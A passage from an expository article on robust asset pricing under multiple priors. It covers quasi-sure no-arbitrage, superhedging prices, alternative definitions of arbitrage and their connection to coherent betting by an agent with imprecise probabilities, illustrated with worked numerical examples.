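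If the trader has several priors, a reference measure can play the same role. This is a single distribution that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under at least one of the priors. For a finite list of priors, their average is a reference measure, but some infinite sets don't have one. Suppose tomorrow's price could be any real number from 90 to 120, and for each number the set contains a distribution that gives it probability 1. A reference measure would have to give all of these uncountably many numbers positive probability. No distribution can, because at most two numbers can each have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can each have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability.

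A less artificial example is a coin of unknown bias that someone tosses forever. Under each possible bias, the long-run share of heads equals that bias with probability one. Any two biases therefore put all their probability on sets of sequences that don't overlap. A reference measure would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many such sets, which no probability measure can do. Traders often face the same difficulty when they are unsure how volatile a stock is.

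*Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models* (Bouchard and Nutz, 2015) lists several standard tools that fail without a reference measure, including the dominated convergence theorem, which justifies exchanging limits and expectations. *Can the L^1-L^∞ Duality Be Restored for Non-Dominated Families of Probability Measures?* (Klein and Köstenberger, 2026) studies a failure closer to the separation argument. With one prior, every continuous linear function of the distributions it dominates is the expected value of some bounded payoff. With many priors, we may be able to find the right payoff on the region where each prior is concentrated but not combine these into a single payoff, because the combination may not be measurable, and then the priors can't assign it an expected value.

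Klein and Köstenberger repair this by adding the missing events to the model, and they show that this is the smallest extension of its kind that works. Their method requires that the set of priors can be broken down into separate distributions, each concentrated on its own region. This holds for several models that traders use, including the Black–Scholes model of stock prices with unknown but constant volatility and drift. They also give a family for which it doesn't hold.

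Langner and Svindland (2026), in *P-Sensitive Functions and Localizations*, consider a payoff that, under each model, is indistinguishable from some member of a given set of payoffs. If there is a reference measure, the payoff must belong to the set, but without one there are always sets for which this inference fails. Checking a claim model by model may therefore not be enough.

### Polar events and NA(𝒫)

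Bouchard and Nutz's definition needs no reference measure. They call an event polar if it is contained in a measurable event that has probability zero under every prior in 𝒫. A statement holds quasi-surely if it is true everywhere except on a polar event. The coin landing on its edge was a polar event because it had probability zero under all of the agent's priors.

Now suppose the trader has two models of the stock price. Prior P1 gives $120, $100 and $90 a probability of 1/3 each, while P2 gives $120 and $100 a probability of 1/2 each. The set 𝒫 contains every mixture of the two, including P1 and P2. A price of $90 has probability zero under P2 but isn't polar, because P1 gives it 1/3. A price of $150 is polar, because every prior in 𝒫 gives it probability zero.

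Quasi-sure no-arbitrage, written NA(𝒫), is the following condition on all trading strategies H:

if the gain from H is zero or more quasi-surely, then it is exactly zero quasi-surely.

In one period the gain is HΔS, where H and ΔS are lists of numbers if there are several stocks. Over many periods the total gain is the sum of these one-period gains, and the trader can change its holdings at each date. Bouchard and Nutz also let the trader buy or sell options at the start and hold them to the end.

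NA(𝒫) holds for the stock. A position of H shares gains 20H at $120 and −10H at $90, and neither price is polar. Both gains are zero or more only if H is zero. If P2 were the only model, buying the stock would be an arbitrage, but a trader who takes both models seriously has no reason to call the purchase riskless, because P1 gives it a 1/3 chance of losing $10 a share.

If every prior in the set is free of arbitrage on its own, then NA(𝒫) holds. A gain that is quasi-surely nonnegative is nonnegative with probability one under each prior. Since no prior allows arbitrage, the gain is zero with probability one under each prior, and so it is zero quasi-surely. The example of P2 shows that the converse is false.

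A trader who rules nothing out also satisfies the condition easily. Suppose 𝒫 contains every distribution over tomorrow's price, and the price can move by any amount in either direction. Any position that gains from a $5 rise then loses from a $5 fall, so the only riskless position is to hold nothing. Bouchard and Nutz extend this to many periods by reflecting the price path at the first date when a strategy is ahead.

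NA(𝒫) depends on the priors only through their polar events. It is therefore the same condition for the market with P1 and P2 as for a market with P1 alone, and changing P1 to give $90 a probability of one in a million would make no difference. This is a strength for someone who trusts a model's list of possibilities more than its probabilities. It also means that adding one prior with a remote possibility of loss can turn an arbitrage into just a good bet.

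### The First Fundamental Theorem

One distribution dominates another if every event that is null under the first is also null under the second. Let 𝒬 be the set of martingale measures that are each dominated by at least one prior in 𝒫. If the market includes options, the measures in 𝒬 must also match their prices. Bouchard and Nutz's First Fundamental Theorem says that the following are equivalent:

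- NA(𝒫) holds.
- For every P in 𝒫 there is a Q in 𝒬 that dominates P.
- 𝒫 and 𝒬 have the same polar events.

With a single prior P, the second condition requires a Q such that P and Q dominate each other. They then have the same null events, as in the classical theorem.

With more than one prior, Q can meet the theorem's condition for P even if P doesn't dominate Q. The only martingale measure that P2 dominates gives $100 probability 1. It doesn't dominate P2, because P2 also gives $120 positive probability. The martingale measure with q = 1/6 gives $120, $100 and $90 probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Since all three are positive, it dominates P2 and every other prior in the set. P1, which is also in 𝒫, dominates this measure, so it meets the condition for P2.

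### The proof in one period

To show that the second condition implies NA(𝒫), suppose that it holds and that some position H gains zero or more quasi-surely. Suppose also that H is an arbitrage, so that under some prior P the gain has a positive probability of being positive. Take a Q in 𝒬 that dominates P. Some prior dominates Q, so Q gives polar events probability zero, and the gain is zero or more with Q-probability one. Because Q dominates P, the gain also has positive Q-probability of being positive. Its expected value under Q must therefore be positive. But Q is a martingale measure, so

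E_Q(HΔS) = H·E_Q(ΔS) = 0,

which is a contradiction.

The other direction requires constructing a suitable Q for each prior P. Bouchard and Nutz consider every distribution R that dominates P, is dominated by some member of 𝒫, and makes the relevant expectations finite. They prove in their "fundamental lemma" that, if NA(𝒫) holds, the expected price changes E_R(ΔS) under these distributions fill a neighbourhood of zero. (With several stocks, the neighbourhood lies within the smallest flat space that contains all the expected changes.) The expected change is therefore exactly zero under some R, and that R is the martingale measure Q we need.

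With one stock, there is nothing to prove if every R gives an expected price change of zero. Suppose instead that some R gives a positive expected change. A fall in the price can't be polar, because then buying the stock would be an arbitrage, so some prior gives a fall positive probability. Averaging this prior with P gives a distribution that dominates P, and putting enough extra weight on falling prices turns it into a distribution R′ with a negative expected change. Since R and R′ have expected changes of opposite sign, some mixture of them has an expected change of zero. If R gives a negative expected change, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

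To find a martingale measure for P2 by this method, we start with R = P2, under which the expected change is +$10. P1 allows a fall, and averaging it with P2 gives probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 for $120, $100 and $90. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.1 and the third by 1.1, then dividing each by their total, gives R′, which has probabilities of 5/32, 5/32 and 22/32 and an expected change of −$3.75. A mixture of 3/11 of R and 8/11 of R′ has an expected change of zero. This mixture has probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so it is the martingale measure with q = 1/4.

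With several stocks, Bouchard and Nutz use a separating hyperplane. If the lemma failed, there would be a nonzero portfolio y whose expected gain was zero or more under every R. This portfolio could not lose except on a polar event, since otherwise the same reweighting would make its expected gain negative. By NA(𝒫), its gain is then quasi-surely zero, so the price change of one stock is a fixed combination of the others' price changes. That stock is redundant, so they remove it and repeat the argument with the remaining stocks.

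Walley's theorem also uses a separating hyperplane, but in a space with one dimension for each outcome. Here the space has one dimension for each stock, however many outcomes there are, so the proof works without a reference measure.

Langner and Svindland give a more direct argument for bounded prices. They leave out portfolios that gain exactly zero quasi-surely and scale the rest to the same size. NA(𝒫) implies that each remaining portfolio has a positive probability of losing under some prior, and the same prior works for all sufficiently similar portfolios. Finitely many such priors cover all the remaining portfolios. Under the average of these priors, every one of those portfolios has a chance of loss, so the average is a single model without arbitrage, and the classical theorem applies to it. In the stock example, the only trades are buying and selling short, and both can lose under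 P1. Blanchard and Carassus use a related idea to characterise NA(𝒫) over many periods.

### Superhedging and the range of prices

The martingale measures also determine what prices a new gamble can have without creating an arbitrage. Suppose a call option gives its owner the right to buy the stock tomorrow for $100. It pays $20 if the stock reaches $120 and nothing otherwise. A seller who wants no risk needs enough money to buy a stock position that covers whatever the option pays.

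The superhedging price π(f) of a payoff f is the least starting money x for which some position H satisfies x + HΔS ≥ f quasi-surely. For the call, this requires

x + 20H ≥ 20, x ≥ 0 and x − 10H ≥ 0.

The smallest x that satisfies all three is 20/3, or about $6.67, with H = 2/3. The seller adds a $60 loan to this and buys two-thirds of a share for $66.67.

| Price tomorrow | Value of 2/3 of a share | Left after repaying $60 | Owed on the call |
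|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $100 | $66.67 | $6.67 | $0 |
| $90 | $60 | $0 | $0 |

Bouchard and Nutz proved that, if NA(𝒫) holds, the superhedging price π(f) is the least upper bound of E_Q(f) over the martingale measures Q in 𝒬, and that some strategy achieves this price whenever it is finite. The call's expected value is 20q under the martingale measure with weight q. Since q is at most 1/3, the maximum is again 20/3.

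One half of the theorem follows from taking expectations. If x + HΔS covers f quasi-surely, then x ≥ E_Q(f) for every Q in 𝒬, because HΔS has expected value zero under Q. So the superhedging price can't be lower than any of these expectations.

For the other half, first subtract a constant from f so that its superhedging price is zero. The proof has to find martingale measures under which the expected value of f comes as close to zero as we like. It begins with distributions that are only approximately martingale measures, and shows that the expected values of ΔS and f can approach zero together. If they couldn't, a separating hyperplane would give numbers y and z and a positive amount α such that

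yΔS + zf ≥ α quasi-surely.

If z is negative, rearranging this inequality gives a way to superhedge f with negative starting capital, which contradicts the assumption that f's price is zero. If z is zero or positive, the trader can superhedge zf with α/2. Adding that hedge to y gives a stock position that gains at least α/2 quasi-surely, which contradicts NA(𝒫).

The last step is to turn the approximate martingale measures into exact ones. The fundamental lemma shows that the trader's models allow expected changes in every relevant direction, so mixing in a small amount of another distribution can cancel whatever expected change is left. As that remaining change shrinks, less of the other distribution is needed, and the expected value of f moves less. This step is why the lemma has to cover a whole neighbourhood of zero, while the First Fundamental Theorem requires only zero itself.

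Carassus (2021), in *Quasi-sure essential supremum and applications to finance*, finds the superhedging price without martingale measures. If we plot the option's payoff against tomorrow's stock price, at the prices that the priors allow, the superhedging price is the height at today's price of the lowest concave curve on or above these points. For the call, the points are (90, 0), (100, 0) and (120, 20), and the curve is the straight line from the first to the last. Its height at today's price of 100 is 20/3, and its slope is 2/3, the number of shares in the hedge.

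The most a buyer can pay for f while hedging away all risk is −π(−f). For the call this is zero, the smallest value of 20q. If the two limits differ, the arbitrage-free prices are exactly those strictly between them, so the call can trade at any price above $0 and below $6.67. The limits are excluded because at $0 the buyer gets a chance of $20 for free, and at $6.67 the seller can set up the hedge in the table and keep $6.67 if the stock stays at $100.

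The call's expected payoff under P2 is $10, more than any of these prices. The expected payoff can lie outside the range because the range depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A trader who believes P2 may think the call is cheap at $6, but buying it risks losing the whole $6.

Natural extension gives the same limits here. Someone who can buy and sell the stock at $100 is like an agent who has named $100 as both its buying and selling price. The probability distributions compatible with those prices are the martingale measures, with q from 0 to 1/3. The call's lower and upper expectations under these measures are 0 and 20/3.

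If the two limits are equal, the payoff has a single arbitrage-free price, and some strategy replicates it exactly except on a polar event. For example, suppose the stock could only go to $120 or $90. Then q would have to be 1/3, and the call's only arbitrage-free price would be $20/3. Holding two-thirds of a share and borrowing $60 would match the call's payoff in both outcomes. More generally, Bouchard and Nutz show that trading can replicate every payoff if and only if 𝒬 contains exactly one measure.

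### What the theorem assumes about measurability

To extend these results to many periods, Bouchard and Nutz solve each period separately and combine the solutions. To do this, they must choose a prior or a number of shares at every point the market might reach. If there are uncountably many such points, the choices must form a measurable function, or the resulting gains may have no well-defined expected value.

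Bouchard and Nutz secure this by assuming that prices are Borel functions, the standard well-behaved kind, and that the sets of priors form an analytic set. An analytic set is the projection of a Borel set onto fewer dimensions, like the shadow of a solid object. These assumptions are awkward to work with because the complement of an analytic set need not be analytic. For instance, the points at which the next period is free of arbitrage form such a complement.

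*Robust No-Arbitrage under Projective Determinacy* (Boistard, Carassus and Issaoui, 2025) replaces both assumptions with a weaker one, that prices and priors are projective. This means they can be built from Borel sets by repeatedly taking projections and complements. The trading strategies are then projective too, and the paper recovers several known characterisations of quasi-sure no-arbitrage.

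This requires an extra axiom of set theory, called projective determinacy. As Carassus and Ferhoune (2025) recount in *Projective functions*, the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove that all projective sets are measurable. Kurt Gödel announced in 1938 that the axioms have a model in which some projective sets are not measurable, and Robert Solovay constructed one in 1970 in which all of them are. Projective determinacy concerns infinite games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given projective set. Under the axiom, one of the players always has a winning strategy. This implies that projective sets are measurable and that the selections needed for the gluing exist.

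The axiom makes no difference to the three-outcome stock, or to any other market with finitely many outcomes and dates, because every set of outcomes is then measurable. An agent that considers only finitely many possibilities can therefore use the theorem without assuming the axiom.

### Other definitions of arbitrage

Some researchers describe a trader's uncertainty as a set of possible scenarios without probabilities. In this pathwise approach, a strategy is riskless if it doesn't lose in any scenario in the set. *A Unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in Discrete Time* (Obłój and Wiesel, 2018) collects eleven definitions of arbitrage from both approaches. Three of the pathwise definitions differ in how much the strategy must gain. Frank Riedel's "one-point arbitrage" never loses and gains in at least one scenario. The "strong arbitrage" of Beatrice Acciaio and colleagues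 gains something in every scenario. Mark Davis and David Hobson require a gain of at least some fixed positive amount in every scenario.

The following table applies these definitions to a stock that costs $100 today, when the trader can buy or sell only that stock.

| Possible prices tomorrow | One-point arbitrage | Strong arbitrage | Gain of a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90, $100 or $120 | no | no | no |
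| $100 or $120 | yes | no | no |
| Anything above $100, up to $120 | yes | yes | no |
| $110 or $120 | yes | yes | yes |

In the third row, a buyer always gains, but the gain may be arbitrarily small. The last column corresponds to a sure loss for whoever set the price, and the first column to a partial loss. A theorem that rules out only the stronger kinds of arbitrage therefore gives the price-setter less protection.

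The choice of definition also affects how many martingale measures a theorem can guarantee. In the second row there is no strong arbitrage, and there is one martingale measure, which assigns probability 1 to $100. But buying the stock can't lose money and may gain $20. Bouchard and Nutz note that the theorem of Acciaio and colleagues provides a single martingale measure, whereas their own provides a family with the same polar events as the priors. The family is important for their general version of the superhedging theorem. Their results on which payoffs trading can replicate require NA(𝒫) and fail under the weaker condition of Acciaio and colleagues, because a superhedging price may then be free of arbitrage under some of the trader's models but not others.

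Carassus studies the absence of "instantaneous profit", meaning a guaranteed gain of at least some fixed positive amount. This condition is even weaker than the absence of strong arbitrage, and she describes it as the minimum requirement for finite superhedging prices. If a share costs $100 today and is sure to be worth $110 or $120 tomorrow, each share bought guarantees a gain of at least $10. By buying enough shares, a trader could then cover any bounded payoff, however large the trader's starting debt. Under P2 alone, the stock may stay at $100, so no such gain is guaranteed and her condition holds, even though the classical no-arbitrage condition fails.

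Matteo Burzoni and colleagues handle remaining arbitrages by discarding every scenario to which no martingale measure gives positive probability, and they prove the superhedging theorem for the rest. In the second row of the table, this removes the $120 scenario and leaves the $100 one. The trader can sometimes use the arbitrage itself to cover the discarded scenarios at no extra cost. This works for the call, since a share bought with borrowed money gains the $20 that the call pays at $120 and loses nothing if the price stays at $100. Obłój and Wiesel show that it also works for sufficiently smooth payoffs when the set of scenarios is regular enough, but they give counterexamples showing that it does not work in general.

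If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the listed scenarios, no scenario is polar, and a quasi-sure arbitrage is the same as a one-point arbitrage. *On robust fundamental theorems of asset pricing in discrete time* (2020) therefore treats the pathwise approach as a special case of the quasi-sure one. Obłój and Wiesel prove that the two approaches are equivalent more generally, under mild technical conditions. Any set of priors has a matching set of scenarios for which the pathwise theorems imply the quasi-sure ones, and any set of scenarios has a matching set of priors for which the quasi-sure theorems imply the pathwise ones. So a trader can start from either scenarios or priors and reach the same fundamental theorem and superhedging prices.

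This agreement covers markets where trading happens only at separate dates. Guo and Obłój (2025), in *Robust Pricing and Hedging of American Options in Continuous Time*, consider the theory complete for such markets but know of no complete theory for continuous trading. The main obstacle is defining a strategy's gain under many models at once when those models may have no possible price paths in common.

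## What does quasi-sure no-arbitrage tell us about the agent?

The trader in the stock example takes prices as given and looks for a riskless gain, whereas the agent who bets with a bookie names prices and may give the bookie such a gain. NA(𝒫) can describe either situation, but it protects the agent only when the agent names the prices.

In the first reading, the agent trades at market prices that it did not choose, and its priors only determine which events count. Bouchard and Nutz describe the role of the priors this way. If NA(𝒫) fails, the agent can make a trade that, according to its priors, cannot lose and might gain, which is good for the agent and bad for whoever set the prices.

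In the second reading, the agent posts the prices and a bookie trades against them. An arbitrage is now a riskless gain for the bookie, again judged by the agent's priors, and NA(𝒫) means the agent doesn't offer the bookie one. The theorem needs a small change here, because Bouchard and Nutz let the trader buy and sell each stock at one price, but an agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 posts separate buying and selling prices. Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2017), in *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove a version that covers both cases. Traders can combine and scale the available trades, but needn't be able to reverse them. A pricing measure must then give each of the bookie's trades an expected gain of zero or less, whereas Bouchard and Nutz require exactly zero.

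Suppose a pricing measure gives H a probability of q. Under this measure, the bookie's expected gain from each trade must be zero or less. Selling the agent a ticket for $0.10 has an expected gain of 0.10 − q, so q must be at least 0.10. Buying a ticket from the agent for $0.80 has an expected gain of q − 0.80, so q can be at most 0.80. The pricing measures are therefore the agent's own priors. With finitely many outcomes, the same is true of any closed convex set of priors if the agent posts its lower and upper expectations as prices for every gamble.

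An agent that follows the unanimity rule always satisfies NA(𝒫) under this second reading, because the bets it accepts can produce a partial loss only on a polar event.

### What NA(𝒫) adds to avoiding sure loss

A single supporting distribution is enough to avoid sure loss, even if it gives probability zero to events that the agent considers possible. NA(𝒫) requires pricing measures that together cover every such event, so it also rules out partial losses on them.

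Suppose the agent accepts a gamble that pays nothing if A happens and loses $1 if it doesn't, even though its priors give not-A a probability between 0.01 and 0.30. This isn't a sure loss, because the agent breaks even if A happens, and the gamble has an expected value of zero under a distribution that makes A certain. But the bookie gains either nothing or $1. A pricing measure can give this trade an expected gain of zero only if it gives not-A probability zero. Since not-A isn't polar, NA(𝒫) fails. The unanimity rule would have stopped the agent from accepting the gamble, because the expected loss is at least $0.01 under every prior.

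Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, use a similar gamble to compare the absence of arbitrage with de Finetti's coherence, which for two-way prices means avoiding sure loss. They prove that prices open to a sure loss always allow an arbitrage, whichever events count as null. The gamble on A shows that prices can allow an arbitrage without being open to a sure loss. Coherent prices require a linear pricing rule that never gives a non-negative payoff a negative value. Arbitrage-free prices require one that also gives a positive value to every payoff that is never negative and is positive on a non-null event.

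They point out that declaring the troublesome event null removes an arbitrage like this one. The agent can still lose if that event happens, as with the free ticket on the coin landing on its edge, so its protection depends on how complete its list of possibilities is.

Their next example has no such remedy. An unknown whole number n is 1 or more, and the agent gives away a gamble that pays $1/n. The agent loses something whatever n is, but the loss can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed loss is guaranteed. The bookie has an arbitrage whichever events count as null. The probability that supports the agent's price of zero is only finitely additive. It gives each number probability zero and the whole set probability one. Under a countably additive prior, some number has positive probability, so giving the gamble away has an expected cost. Under the unanimity rule, an agent with even one such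 prior would refuse to do it.

### Superhedging and natural extension

The superhedging price is an upper expectation, calculated like the agent's selling price but with the martingale measures 𝒬 in place of 𝒫. For the call option, superhedging and natural extension gave the same limits because both calculate the best price that existing trades can justify. A buying price α for f is justified if f − α pays at least as much as some combination of those trades. Natural extension uses the bets that the agent already accepts, whereas superhedging uses trades in the market. Superhedging also ignores polar events, but when there are finitely many outcomes and none is polar, the two calculations are the same. In the general setting of Burzoni and colleagues, the superhedging price is again an upper expectation, even when traders can't reverse every trade.

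The two theories treat the ends of the price range differently. Schervish and colleagues show that a new gamble can take any price in the closed interval between its two limits without making the prices incoherent, but only prices strictly inside the interval are guaranteed to be free of arbitrage. For example, the call option's lower limit of $0 is a coherent price but allows an arbitrage.

Schervish and colleagues also find that coherent prices can always be extended to a new gamble, while arbitrage-free prices sometimes can't. Suppose the outcomes are again the whole numbers, every finite set of them is null, and a $1 ticket on any single number is free. These prices allow no arbitrage, since each ticket pays only on a null event. Now add a gamble that pays $1/n when the outcome is n. For any k, free tickets can cover its payoffs on the first k numbers, and 1/k dollars in cash covers the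 rest. So its price can't be positive, but at a price of zero the buyer gains in every outcome.

Bouchard and Nutz's framework excludes this case. Each prior is countably additive, so a countable union of polar events is polar. If every whole number were polar, the set of all outcomes would be polar too, which is impossible because every prior gives that set probability one. Their theorem guarantees at least one arbitrage-free price when NA(𝒫) holds.

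The theories are also related through their proofs. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo report in *Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* that every argument they know for the existence of finitely additive pricing measures rests on de Finetti's coherence principle.

### Which of the agent's models are free of arbitrage?

An agent that trades at market prices might ask whether each of its models, taken alone, rules out arbitrage. *No-arbitrage with multiple-priors in discrete time* (Blanchard and Carassus, 2019) defines two alternatives to NA(𝒫). Strong no-arbitrage requires every prior in the set to be free of arbitrage, and weak no-arbitrage requires this of at least one. Under the paper's assumptions, the strong condition implies NA(𝒫), which implies the weak condition. Neither implication can be reversed.

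The stock with models P1 and P2 satisfies NA(𝒫) but not the strong condition, because P2 allows an arbitrage. Blanchard and Carassus give another such example, in which the price is multiplied by an "up" or a "down" factor, both uncertain. Suppose the "up" factor lies between 0.95 and 1.20 and the "down" factor between 0.80 and 0.90. One possible model has factors of 0.95 and 0.85, so the stock falls either way and selling it short is an arbitrage. NA(𝒫) still holds, because other models allow the price to rise.

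They use two stocks to show that the weak condition doesn't imply NA(𝒫). In one model, the first stock never falls and may rise. In the other, the first stock doesn't move, while the second may rise or fall. The second model is free of arbitrage, since the only stock that moves can move either way. But if the set contains both models and their mixtures, buying the first stock can't lose money under any prior and makes money with positive probability under some.

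Another of their examples has two periods. A stock costs $2, and the agent's models of the first period are the mixtures of two possibilities: the price stays at $2, or it moves to $1 or $3 with equal probability. In the second period, the price rises to $3 if it stayed at $2, and otherwise moves up or down by $1 with equal probability. Under the model in which the price always moves in the first period, there is no arbitrage. But the agent can wait until the end of the first period and buy one share only if the price is still $2. This strategy never loses, and it gains $1 if the price stays at $2, which is possible under every other model.

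These examples suggest two conditions that a single prior P* must meet to guarantee NA(𝒫) for the whole set. P* must be free of arbitrage at every point that the other priors can reach, except on polar events, even at points to which P* itself gives probability zero. It must also let prices move in as many independent directions as the full set does. Blanchard and Carassus prove that NA(𝒫) holds exactly when the set contains such a P*.

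From this they derive their main theorem, that NA(𝒫) holds if and only if 𝒫 has a subset with the same polar events in which every prior is free of arbitrage. In one period, they build the subset by mixing P* with each prior in 𝒫, always giving P* positive weight. In the stock example, P1 can serve as P*, so the subset contains every mixture of P1 and P2 except P2 itself. Every prior in the subset gives positive probability to $120, $100 and $90, so none allows an arbitrage.

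Blanchard and Carassus show that, under technical conditions, a cautious agent can discard priors in this way without changing its best worst-case expected utility. Mixtures with a tiny weight on P1 come as close to P2 as we like, so removing P2 doesn't change the greatest lower bound on expected utility.

Their theorem assumes that the set of priors for each period is convex, and it can fail without that assumption. Suppose the agent has only two models, one in which a $100 stock is sure to rise to $110 and one in which it is sure to fall to $90. NA(𝒫) holds, because any position that gains under one model loses under the other. Yet each model allows an arbitrage on its own, so no suitable subset exists. An equal mixture of the two would be free of arbitrage, but it isn't in the agent's set.

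Boistard and colleagues prove both characterisations in their projective setting. This settles a conjecture of Carassus and Ferhoune, who had shown that NA(𝒫) holds whenever a suitable P* exists but had not shown the converse.

### The ticket at $0.90

NA(𝒫) depends on the priors only through their polar events, which limits what it can tell us about the agent's bets.

Suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 and tickets on H trade at $0.90. A buyer gains $0.10 if H happens and loses $0.90 if it doesn't, and a seller does the reverse. The agent considers both outcomes possible, so any trade could lose money and NA(𝒫) holds. The only martingale measure gives H a probability of 0.90. This probability is outside the agent's range, but the measure has the same polar events as the agent's set of priors.

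If H has probability p, buying a ticket at this price has an expected gain of p − 0.90, which ranges from −$0.80 to −$0.10 across the agent's priors. So under every prior, the agent's expected loss is at least $0.10 per ticket, yet nobody can arbitrage the agent. Quasi-sure no-arbitrage would also hold at $0.99, or at any other price strictly between $0 and $1.

Under any of the four rules for choosing, the agent would not buy at $0.90 when it could do nothing instead. The protection against this loss comes from the rule, since NA(𝒫) does not limit how far prices can be from the agent's beliefs.

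Burzoni and colleagues identify the extra assumption that would link the two. They call a market viable if its prices could prevail among some group of agents who are all content not to trade, and if every payoff that counts as a gain appeals to at least one of those agents. They prove that a market is viable exactly when it has no arbitrage, including arbitrages that traders can only approximate. What counts as a gain depends on the agents' shared ranking of payoffs.

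If they agree only that a payoff is better when it is at least as high quasi-surely, the pricing measures need only have the same polar events as the priors. The $0.90 ticket satisfies this condition. If they also agree that a payoff is better when its expected value is at least as high under every prior, the pricing measures must themselves belong to the set of priors (assuming the set is closed and convex). Selling a ticket at $0.90 then counts as an arbitrage, because its expected gain is at least $0.10 under every prior. For the agent's range, only prices strictly between $0.10 and $0.80 would be viable. This stronger condition ties prices to beliefs, but only by extending the word "arbitrage" to bets that can lose.

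A group of agents is required because one cautious agent can overlook a riskless gain. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is a number from 0 to 1, and an agent that uses the worst-case rule has that many dollars. It is offered a free ticket that pays $1 unless the number is exactly 0. The ticket never loses money, but the agent's worst case is $0 with or without it, so the agent is indifferent. An agent can therefore be content not to trade even when it faces an arbitrage.

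### No-arbitrage as the basis of rationality

An agent can satisfy the no-arbitrage condition and still make bets that look bad under all its priors. Nau and McCardle (1991) nevertheless argue, in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, that the condition is the core principle behind theories of individual decisions, markets and games. They reject as unrealistic the usual requirement that an agent rank every pair of options, and let it post separate buying and selling prices. Their basic theorem is the finite form of Walley's, with stakes small enough that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't make a combination of acceptable bets unacceptable.

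They also deny that the supporting probabilities have to be the agent's beliefs. In their account, the probability that prices reveal for an outcome is proportional to

(the agent's probability for the outcome) × (the value of an extra dollar to the agent in that outcome).

Suppose an agent thinks H has probability 0.80, and an extra dollar is worth 2.25 times as much to it if H happens as if it doesn't. Weighting each probability by the value of a dollar gives 0.80 × 2.25 = 1.80 for H and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for not-H, so the agent's bets reveal a probability of 1.80/2.00 = 0.90 for H. It can sensibly pay $0.90 for a small ticket that pays $1 if H happens, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected payout. The agent considered so far can't justify a price that differs from its probability in this way, because a dollar is worth the same to it in every outcome.

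Even the currency can change the revealed probabilities. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an agent pays a third of a dollar for a $1 ticket on each of three outcomes. A euro will be worth $1.10 in the first outcome, $1.20 in the second and $1.30 in the third. If the tickets pay €1 and the agent pays in euros, its prices become 0.306, 0.333 and 0.361. Its beliefs haven't changed, but a euro is worth more in the third outcome than in the first.

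The case for no-arbitrage is most convincing when the agent can trade in a market. Nau and McCardle consider a company that can pay to postpone a decision about building a plant. The right to postpone is worth $67.68 next year if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A traded security costs $20 now and will be worth $36 or $12 in the same two cases, and the interest rate is 8 per cent. Buying 2.82 units of the security and borrowing $31.33 costs $25.07 and produces the same payoffs as the right. A conventional analysis that gives good conditions a probability of one half values the right at $28.20. But whatever the company believes about next year, it would waste money by paying more than $25.07 for the right, because it can reproduce the payoffs at that price.

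The principle also applies to groups. Suppose one agent's probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 and another's from 0.85 to 0.95. Neither agent alone is open to a sure loss, but a bookie can buy a ticket on H from the first for $0.80 and sell it to the second for $0.85. In Nau and McCardle's account, a market is free of such opportunities exactly when at least one distribution supports every agent's prices. They think trade brings this about, because bookies and arbitrageurs put pressure on agents whose prices conflict with those of others.

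For games, they use a test closer to NA(𝒫), in which an outside observer must not be able to make bets with the players where the observer cannot lose and may win. An outcome passes if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and no player expects to gain by disobeying. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) still treats no-arbitrage as the most elementary axiom of rationality, for both individuals and groups.

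Quasi-sure no-arbitrage is hard to dispute as a minimum standard, because an agent that fails it gives away money it had no reason to risk. But Nau and McCardle's argument from market pressure doesn't show that the standard is enough. An agent that kept buying tickets at $0.90 would also lose money on average, whichever of its priors was right, and its trading partners would only need to take a favourable risk to profit from it.

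## Does the protection last through a sequence of bets?

In a single round, the unanimity rule protects the agent because it accepts only bets that are acceptable under every prior in its set. A sequence of rounds gives the bookie more options, because the agent changes its prices as it learns between bets, and the bookie can see how the early bets turn out before choosing the next offer.

The protection still holds if the agent updates prior by prior, conditioning every prior on the evidence by Bayes' rule and keeping the set of results. At each step it accepts a bet only if the bet has no expected loss under any updated prior. If a prior gave the observed history probability zero, Bayes' rule can't update it, so the agent drops it from the set.

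### Why the total can't be a sure loss

Suppose there are n rounds, and let Xₜ be the agent's net payoff from the bet it accepts in round t. The bookie may choose this bet in the light of the history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. Take any prior p in the original set 𝒫. The agent's rule ensures that E_p(Xₜ | h) ≥ 0 after every history that has positive probability under p. By the law of iterated expectations, today's expected value of Xₜ is the average of these conditional expected values, weighted by the probabilities of the histories:

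E_p(Xₜ) = Σₕ p(h) E_p(Xₜ | h) ≥ 0.

Adding up the rounds gives E_p(X₁ + … + Xₙ) ≥ 0 for every p in 𝒫. A sure loss would have a negative expected value under every prior, so the bookie can't construct one.

The bookie can't construct a quasi-sure arbitrage either. Suppose the agent's total is quasi-surely zero or less. Then its expected value under each prior is at most zero and, by the result above, at least zero, so it is exactly zero. Because the total is also almost surely not positive under each prior, it must equal zero with probability one under every prior. The bookie can therefore gain only on a polar event.

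For example, suppose the agent receives a report, either favourable or unfavourable, before it finds out whether H happens. Its low model gives a favourable report a probability of 0.20, and its high model gives it 0.60. The table shows how each model's probability for H changes. The agent's set contains both models and all their mixtures, so the first row shows its buying prices for a $1 ticket on H and the second row shows its selling prices.

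| Probability of H | Today | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| High model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

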